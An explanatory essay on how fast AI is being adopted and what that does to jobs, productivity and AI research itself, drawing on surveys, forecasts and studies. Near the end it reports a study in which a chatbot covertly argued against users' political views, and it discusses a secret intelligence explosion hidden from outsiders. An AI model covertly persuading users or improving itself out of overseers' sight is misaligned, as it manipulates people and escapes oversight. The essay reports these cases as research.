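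Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with published analyses of conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and no two of the four sources agreed closely (every correlation was below 0.4). One reason is that the software that sorts conversations into tasks doesn't know the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is editing a document, but O*NET classes the task as drafting legal documents. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chatbot records and 22% in the survey. Relying on the records alone would make AI use look much more concentrated than it is.

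Experience with AI seems to explain some of the variation between people in the same job. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suited AI were also more likely to use it at home. Age, education and sex explained little. The researchers think that learning to use AI takes effort upfront, which people put in for one task where the benefit is obvious before applying the skill to others. If so, existing users will keep using AI for more tasks for a while even if no new users arrive, much as Iowa farmers tried hybrid corn on a small plot before planting it across the whole farm. But the evidence also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that keen people start earlier and use AI for more things.

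### Hours of work

The share of working hours spent using AI comes closest to measuring depth across the whole economy. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the Real-Time Population Survey and reports that workers used generative AI during 4.1% of their hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The most recent figure, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, is 5.3% for August 2026, when 40.5% of workers used AI for their jobs. Dividing 5.3% by 40.5% implies that the average user spends about 13% of working time with AI, or a little over five hours of a 40-hour week.

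Both August figures are lower than those for May, when 45% of workers used AI. About 3,500 workers answer each round, so chance alone would rarely move the share of users by more than two or three points. The cause of the fall is unclear. The 45% used in the comparison with the internet may have been a high point or an overestimate, since August's figure is about the same as the previous November's.

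Other surveys did not show this drop. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 21% at the end of May to 23% in late August. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. That polling includes use at home, so it does not contradict a dip at work. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of working-age adults using AI for any purpose barely moved, from 62% in May to 61% in August. If both the Epoch AI polling and the Real-Time Population Survey are right, AI gained few new users over the summer while many existing users began using it almost daily.

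### Occupations, industries and countries

A summary with the same title as the Bick paper, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), lists the occupations with the most and least AI use. The tasks below come from the same data.

| | Most use | Least use |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Computer and information research scientists, 87% | Animal caretakers, 5% |
| | Information security analysts, 85% | Receptionists and information clerks, 8% |
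| | Network and computer systems administrators, 82% | Licensed practical and vocational nurses, 10% |
| Tasks | Reading documents for technical information, 61% | Driving trucks, none |
| | Preparing research reports, 61% | Presenting menus to customers, none |
| | Analysing data to find trends, 58% | Collecting specimens from patients, none |

Receptionists are the exception on this list, since much of their work is answering questions and handling information, which chatbots do well. Economists often try to predict AI use from "exposure scores", estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could help with. Depending on the score, these account for between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations. Medical secretaries have a predicted rate of 61% but an actual rate of 17%, probably because they handle confidential records and mistakes can have serious consequences.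 Special education teachers (71%) and even laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49%) use AI about twice as much as predicted, though the laundry figure could be quite inaccurate because small occupations have few respondents. The overall pattern still fits the idea that people who decide how to do their own work find uses for AI, while people who work under strict rules often can't.

In a 2024 survey of German workers, exposure scores also predicted actual use only moderately well. The researchers' explanation is that even if AI can do a task, workers might do it better or AI might cost too much.

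Among firms, industry seems to matter more than size. In the Census survey at the end of 2025, about a third of professional services firms and 30% of financial firms used AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Use also varies within industries. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Size makes less difference, except among the largest firms. In autumn 2026, 23% of firms with one to four staff used AI, slightly more than firms with five to nineteen. One reason may be that a sole trader can start using a chatbot without asking a legal department.

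Country comparisons are less reliable because the questions differ. Eurostat found that about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in 2025, ranging from nearly half in Denmark to under a fifth in Romania. Only about 15% had used it for work, but that share isn't comparable to the American figure of around 40% of workers because it includes students and pensioners. In the poorest countries, only about a third of people are online, which limits chatbot use further.

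### A hundred million users in two months

The claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months comes from analysts at the bank UBS, who estimated how many people used it at least once in January 2023. A popular chart compares those two months with the months or years that other services took.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Besides their point about social networks, they argue that the other services in the chart faced obstacles that ChatGPT did not. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix launched with few titles and charged a subscription. Other apps have grown at least as fast as ChatGPT, including the game Pokémon Go and Threads, a social network that drew its first users from Instagram but later proved somewhat disappointing.

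Their main objection is that the chart covers only two months, and the difficult part of adoption, rearranging work around a new tool, takes longer. They give much lower figures for more demanding uses. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, only 12% of doctors reported asking AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

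The slowdown they saw after the first rush did not last. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. Their figures on thinking models and doctors are also from 2024 and 2025.

### Jobs and productivity

So far, few firms using AI report that it has changed their total employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7% of firms using AI saw no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change. Weighting the answers by number of staff gives almost the same result.

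Yotzov and colleagues asked about a longer period and got a similar answer. More than 90% of the executives they surveyed said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, measured as sales per employee. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, a figure sometimes misquoted as the average for workers in general.

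Workers, on the other hand, say that AI saves them time. In August 2026 the savings came to 2.1% of all working hours, or about two hours a week for each user. The figure is approximate, because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, but even if it is right, it doesn't conflict with what the executives said. If every saved hour had produced something extra, output would be about 2% higher after nearly four years of ChatGPT. That is around half a per cent a year, which an executive comparing sales per employee over three years couldn't distinguish from the effects of changing prices and demand. The actual gain was presumably smaller, since some of the saved time would have gone into breaks or extra polish.

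Few firms have reorganised to get more out of AI. Of those using it, 64% told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing about the business to do so. About 15% had trained staff, about 15% had built new ways of working, and just over 1% had hired someone with AI skills. Most are at the stage of a textile mill that had replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but not yet changed how it worked. Among firms where AI had taken over some of the employees' tasks, the share saying it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. But firms where AI had taken over any tasks were about a tenth of AI users, who were about a fifth of all firms, so those reporting a large number were a little more than one firm in a thousand.

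Bonney and colleagues found that firms which had built AI into their business functions and invested in their operations were more likely to have shrinking employment. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' use of AI for their own tasks made no difference. This fits the idea that how deeply a firm uses AI matters more than how widely. It doesn't establish that AI caused the job losses, because a firm that is already cutting costs might buy AI to help do so.

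The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP and reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy (summarized in Smith, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Stanford Digital Economy Lab).

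The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not the fall in the exposed group's employment. Suppose each group had 100 young workers when ChatGPT came out. If the less exposed group has since grown to 110, the exposed group would now have 89. If the less exposed group has grown to 120, the exposed group would have 97. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people; dismissals did not rise much.

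A 19% shortfall is compatible with 96% of firms reporting no change. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 workers would now be 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations if hiring had kept pace. A 19% shortfall removes about eight of them. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is about one job per 1,000 workers every six months, or one job every five years in a firm with 100 workers. The Census Bureau asked about the last six months, so nine in ten such firms could truthfully have answered that nothing had changed. A manager who leaves a junior post unfilled may also not attribute it to AI.

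Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. The evidence for an AI effect is that the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and that it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to assist. However, the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, and estimates that allow for how much each firm was hiring overall have become more sensitive to the exact method. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, other researchers have found reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain, but they date it from 2022, and ChatGPT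 came out only at the end of that year. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet answer the question definitively.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to check whether unemployment among new American graduates jumped in June, July and August 2026, as some business leaders had predicted. They found no jump, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase that summer. The payroll researchers, by contrast, studied employment in particular occupations. A graduate who fails to get a junior programming job and goes to work in a shop is missing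 from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed.

Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, those whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed thought AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Their employees instead expected AI to raise employment, by 0.5%.

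## The case that AI could change things suddenly

The executives forecast that productivity will grow about as much over the next three years as it does in one ordinary year. People who expect more abrupt change often accept that corn, motors and the internet spread gradually. They doubt that AI will follow the same pattern, because it could take over a whole job once it is reliable enough and can help build its successor.

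### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an AI agent closes a company's monthly accounts, a job of 100 steps in which any mistake spoils the result. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the job correctly about 90% of the time.

Suppose an accountant needs ten hours to do the job by hand. Checking the agent's version takes two hours, and if it is wrong, the accountant does the job by hand.

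| Reliability per step | Whole job succeeds | Accountant's hours per job, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 10.7 |
| 99% | 37% | 8.3 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 5.9 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2.1 |

The 98% agent wastes the accountant's time, while the 99.9% agent saves seven hours out of ten. If the error rate per step halved every six months, the agent would go from 98% to 99.9% in a little over two years. Its progress would be steady, but the accountant would see a useless tool turn into one that does most of the work. At 99.99% the firm might stop checking, which would save two more hours.

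In the calculation, any mistake makes the whole job fail, but agents can often notice a failed step and try again, as accountants do. Jobs also differ in length, and at the same rate of progress, a job of 1,000 steps would reach any given success rate about 20 months after a job of 100 steps. A single occupation could therefore change suddenly while the economy as a whole changed gradually, much as firms with different thresholds produced a gradual curve.

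### A wave or a tide

If errors built up like this in ordinary work, AI would nearly always fail at long tasks until it suddenly began to succeed. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a crashing wave, and contrasts it with a rising tide, in which AI gets better at short and long tasks together. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens, who led the research at MIT, compared the first to a wave that suddenly knocks over a few people on a beach and the second to a tide that rises around everyone.

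To find out which is happening, the researchers started with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, the database behind Bick and colleagues' survey. They used an AI model to pick out the 63% of tasks for which a chatbot might cut the time needed by at least 10%. Another model wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. Americans with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and about 60,000 ratings.

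Of all the answers, 60% were good enough to use as they were, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Starting from 60%, the success rate fell only to about 53% for tasks that take a person ten times as long. In the accounting example, where every step has to go right, ten times as many steps would lower the success rate from 60% to 0.6^10, or less than 1%. Earlier tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mostly used programming and research tasks. The relationship METR found would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34% for tasks ten times as long.

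AI progress was fast but smooth. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models succeeded 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that continues, they will succeed at most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

The study's design made a wave hard to see, though. Each prompt had to contain everything needed for the task in about 150 words, and answers were limited to 700 words. The models could not open files, use other software or ask a colleague questions. In jobs that require those things, an early mistake can ruin everything after it. The study is therefore good evidence about tasks like drafting a letter or an analysis, but much weaker evidence about tasks like closing the accounts. It also tested no models released after August 2025.

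A rising tide could still be abrupt for employers. Task length matters so little that tasks of very different lengths reach the same standard at nearly the same time. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months on the researchers' trend, so ten-hour tasks would reach any chosen standard only nine months after one-hour tasks. If firms waited for 90% success, tasks from six minutes to five days long would all reach it within about two and a half years of each other. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments have several years to prepare. They also warn that office workers may have trouble finding safer text-based work, because AI is improving at all of it.

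They treat their forecast for 2030 as an upper limit, since computing power and research methods may improve more slowly in future. In 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of the "thinking" models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Such measures become unreliable when the tests get too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems in METR's tests, so METR could no longer say how capable the model was. Some of the apparent acceleration might therefore have been a statistical artefact.

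### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

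"Twice as fast" is a rough figure. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the newsletter writer Lorica (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. On the other hand, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so METR was not hoping to confirm this result.

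Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' labour. AI improves because companies train it with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.

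Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the increase at four to nine times. She then raises it to about ten, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. The two figures are strikingly close, but workers' own estimates of time saved are rough, and Cotra's figure depends on her assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

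Cotra worries that this speed-up could compound through recursive self-improvement. Simply extending the pattern leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within about a year. But her arithmetic also gives sceptics some support, because in the example nine times the labour yields only three times the discoveries and twice the overall progress. A further tenfold increase in labour, with no extra computing power, would make progress only about 2.6 times faster, or less if ideas kept getting harder to find. The acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough labour to outweigh these diminishing returns. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed its analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report.

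Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing for its share sale on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

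### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

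They used several methods, and most gave dates close together.

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's earlier model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

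The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company and several use the same METR estimate. If that estimate is too high, the resulting dates will be too early. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

The record of the *AI 2027* scenario gives reasons to think it could be too fast or too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, however, they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their own model had underestimated AI's effect, since in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report now implied. The forecasters changed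 their minds when they saw new evidence, but a forecast that can move by more than a year in three months is a weak basis for planning around any particular date.

### How fast a slow takeoff would be

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, proposed using economic output to distinguish slow takeoffs from fast ones. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without a complete four-year doubling before it.

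World output now takes about twenty years to double. In a "slow" takeoff it would double in four, which requires growth of 19% a year. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, among the fastest sustained growth on record, and took about seven years to double. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean the entire world growing nearly twice as fast as China did. Experts who expect one are predicting much faster economic change than the spread of the internet brought.

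Christiano expected a slow takeoff, arguing that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is still enormously useful, and people will already have put it to work. This assumes that people can adopt AI quickly. If hospitals, builders and regulators take years to adjust, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, AI's abilities could advance rapidly while economic output barely changed. Economic statistics would then give almost no warning, and evidence from inside AI companies, like METR's, would matter more.

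### Falling costs and ready-made jobs

High prices have slowed the adoption of many technologies, but the price of AI is falling fast. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. In the earlier model where halving the price every year took adoption from 10% to 90% in 2.6 years, a fall this fast would do it in about eight months.

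A fall in the price of computing would cause sudden adoption only if that price were the main obstacle. Suppose it costs a firm $10 to have AI handle a customer's complaint, of which $1 pays for computing and $9 pays staff to check the answers and keep the system connected to the firm's records. If the price of computing falls 13-fold, the total drops only to $9.08, and further price cuts could save less than 8 cents more.

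An AI that fitted into an existing job would reduce the $9. It could look up the customer's records itself and ask a colleague when unsure, and it would need no more checking than a competent new employee. Patel's comparison with hiring assumes this kind of AI.

There is little direct evidence that AI can already do this across the economy. Mertens and colleagues point out that their survey gave the models all the information they needed. In a real firm, giving AI that information may be difficult, expensive or against the rules, and small firms may find the cost especially hard to justify. Most firms that use AI have not reorganised for it, which could mean either that AI fitted in easily or that they use it only for minor tasks.

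### What mathematics does not have to wait for

The change came quickly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of results from AI. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. In mid-2025, AI had only matched the best high-school students in the world's leading mathematics competition.

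The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 372 results on open problems in a single day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

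OpenAI had set its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got a result on about 9% of them. In most jobs, such as handling insurance claims, that success rate would be far too low. In mathematics, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean, so reliability matters much less than it did for the accounting agent. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had asked, which Lean can't confirm. But a computer does most of the checking here, whereas the accounting agent was expensive because its work took two hours to check.

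Clear answers also help during training, because an AI can practise on problems and find out immediately whether it was right. Understanding AI notes that benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and mathematics has unusually many of these. Researchers also don't have to recruit patients, wait for crops to grow or obtain a licence. A few people at one company can solve a problem without persuading anyone else to change how they work.

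OpenAI's 372 results have not yet changed much outside mathematics. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is so small that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. When he wrote, people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent her career working towards one of the results, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and could not read the paper without AI's help. Aaronson is confident that the ideas will eventually be useful once mathematicians understand them, unless people leave the understanding to AI too.

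Software and AI research share several features with mathematics. Programmers can test code in seconds, benchmarks give quick scores, and AI companies are the first to use their own products. Medicine and law have few of these features. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because experiments on large AI models need a lot of expensive computing and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. Still, it suggests that the field most likely to change abruptly is the one that determines how fast AI improves, so slow adoption in hospitals and courts may not hold back AI itself.

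### Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, was the main writer of *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He argued that slow institutions don't necessarily mean slow adoption, because people in cautious professions can start using chatbots on their own. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system while its doctors consult chatbots on their phones. He also denied that the need for real-world experience strictly limits AI progress, since future systems may learn much more from much less experience.

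Narayanan and Kapoor can answer the first argument by pointing out that a count of doctors who use AI measures only breadth, but they have a weaker answer to the second, which depends on abilities that AI either will or will not acquire. They see the two positions as rival accounts of how the world works, so the same evidence can seem decisive to one side and irrelevant to the other. They announced that they would write a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team instead of continuing to trade rebuttals.

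The signatories also expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, while perhaps still failing at some everyday tasks. METR's difficulty in finding hard enough problems is consistent with the benchmark prediction. The signatories agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly inside a company without outsiders knowing, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. METR's investigation was a modest form of such monitoring, though it depended on Anthropic's permission and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

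One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions can already be tested. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argued that people are close to the limit of what is possible at some tasks, so AI will not far surpass them there as it did in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

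The prediction still holds on a strict reading, because someone who gives to charity may not be acting against their own interests. But the reason behind it, that trained persuaders are already nearly as persuasive as anyone can be, now looks wrong. How much such skill changes daily life depends on how people encounter it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case.

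### Why the speed matters

Workers may fare very differently in a sudden change than in a gradual one, even if both end in the same place. Esposito and Zhang simulated a model economy in which AI becomes 50% more efficient at using computing power and starting a new business project becomes easier. Firms can use the better AI to save labour straight away, but they need time to find customers for the extra output. Each firm closes about half of that gap in three and a half years.

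| | Whole gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours of work | 4.6%, immediately | 0.23%, after nearly four years |
| Largest fall in real wages | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Hours back to where they would have been | After 3 years | After nearly 7 years |
| Hours after 15 years | 0.3% higher | 0.3% higher |

In a workforce of 160 million, about the size of America's, a 4.6% fall is equivalent to more than seven million full-time jobs, compared with fewer than 400,000 on the gradual path. American payrolls fell by about 6% in the recession that began at the end of 2007, so the sudden fall would be roughly three quarters as large. The gradual fall is much smaller because new products and new hiring have time to make up for most of the labour that AI saves.

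The harm comes from the model's assumption that firms take time to sell more. When firms can expand instantly, even a sudden gain cuts hours by only 0.07%. The recovery is also uncertain, because hours are still about 0.5% lower after 15 years if people take more of their higher income as free time. Both authors work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI, so they have some interest in concluding that the work comes back.

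The size of the simulated gain also calls for caution. At Epoch AI's rate, it takes under two months for the cost of a given level of AI performance to fall by as much as this 50% improvement implies. Costs have been falling that fast without a collapse in hours, so computing costs cannot be the main thing holding firms back. The simulation is therefore more useful for comparing a fast arrival with a slow one than for predicting how many jobs AI will remove.

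Payroll data through the first quarter of 2026 show no drop like the simulated sudden one. The seven-year path would look the same as no effect in these data, because its dip of a quarter of a per cent is too small to stand out. Esposito and Zhang also simulated a gain that spreads over two years. When firms were at least as slow to expand as in the main case, hours fell by 1.1% to 1.9%, enough to show up as an economy-wide stall in employment.

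## How on/off claims mislead

In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, AI disrupts work in both economies, but at the worst point, working hours fall twenty times as far on the sudden path as on the gradual one. A yes-or-no answer to "did AI disrupt work?" hides that difference. Statisticians can measure how much such answers leave out, and psychologists have studied how readily people give them anyway. People who reject the on/off framing also make mistakes, some of them equally serious.

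### What a yes-or-no split throws away

Dichotomising means turning a graduated quantity into a yes or a no, for example by sorting workers into heavy and light users of AI. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated what this does to a correlation, a number that is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they rise exactly in step. If both quantities follow a bell curve, splitting one of them multiplies the correlation by

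h ÷ √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of cases on one side of the cut, and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. A split in the middle gives 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40. If a researcher is looking for a correlation of 0.30 among 80 people, splitting the data in the middle gives the same chance of detecting it as using the full measurements from only 50 people.

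Splitting people into two groups weakens a correlation more when the split is far from the middle. Only 13% of the employees in Gallup's survey used AI every day. If reliance on AI followed a bell curve, sorting people into daily users and everyone else would shrink a correlation of 0.50 to 0.31.

More than half of workers don't use AI at all, so reliance on it is highly skewed. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts dichotomising in such cases, which makes separating users from non-users more defensible than most splits. But it still puts someone who uses AI for an hour a week in the same group as someone who uses it for twenty. Cohen thought that methods that use all the measurements are much better than a split, even for oddly shaped data.

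A split can also make similar cases look different. If a survey counts a firm as "AI-driven" when the firm uses AI for more than 5% of its working hours, the survey groups a firm at 4% with one at 0%, and a firm at 6% with one at 40%. Yet the 4% and 6% firms differ by only two percentage points.

*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, describes a simulated sample of 50 people in which two variables had a statistically significant correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer significant. Splitting both reduced it to 0.06.

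Splitting can even produce false effects. In another of their examples, one of two related variables had no influence of its own on the outcome, but it appeared to have one after both were split. This could easily happen with AI. Suppose productivity depends on a firm's hours of AI use and not on its size, but large firms use AI for more hours. If researchers record only "uses AI" and "large", large users will look more productive than small users, and the difference will seem to come from size.

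One of the most quoted figures in the AI debate is a yes-or-no count. In August 2025, researchers at MIT reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, and technology shares fell. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, explained that "failing" meant not delivering a return on investment, and thought the headline somewhat misleading. Wilkins, in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, reported the figure as 95% of American companies that adopted AI getting no new revenue from it. This changed the count from pilots to companies and the measure from return on investment to new revenue, although a project can pay for itself by cutting costs alone.

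Even an accurate failure rate is little help in judging whether the money was well spent. Suppose 100 pilots cost $100,000 each and 95 of them earn nothing, for a failure rate of 95%. If the other five earn $4 million each, the companies have spent $10 million and earned $20 million. If those five earn $400,000 each, the failure rate is the same, but the companies have lost $8 million.

### Counting for and against

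People often split evidence in this way without being asked to. In six studies with 1,851 participants, Matthew Fisher of Carnegie Mellon University and Frank Keil of Yale found that people tend to sort evidence into two bins and compare how much is in each, paying too little attention to how strong each piece is (*The Binary Bias*, 2018).

The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes the main experiment. Fisher and Keil gave 605 people 17 claims about one topic, such as whether a new drug affects hunger. One claim might be that a group of scientists found the drug made hunger twice as likely, and another might be that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then rated their overall impression of the evidence.

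The researchers compared the ratings with an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other. The ratings followed this score, and the first claim people saw also influenced their ratings. The score predicted judgments in two further studies that used bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and when people judged menu prices or factories' carbon dioxide emissions.

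Suppose five studies measure how an AI tool affects programmers, and three find that it makes them 5% slower while two find that it makes them 40% faster. The imbalance score is two minus three, or −1, which suggests that the tool slows people down, even though the average effect is a 13% speedup.

Some surveys count the firms that report an effect but don't measure its size. When the Census Bureau asked firms that use AI about its effect on their total employment, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These figures can't show whether AI creates more jobs than it destroys, because a firm that hired one person counts the same as a firm that cut a thousand jobs.

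Fisher and Keil's participants judged short claims with nothing at stake. People who follow AI closely may do better, or worse if they have already picked a side. No other team seems to have repeated the six studies exactly, but *Weighting ratings* (Ocean, 2023) tested a related idea with about 1,300 people who judged products from their star ratings. The results only partly supported the binary bias. On average across two experiments, people treated three- and four-star ratings as worth about 4.4 stars each, a five-star rating as worth 4.7 and a one-star rating as worth only 0.3.

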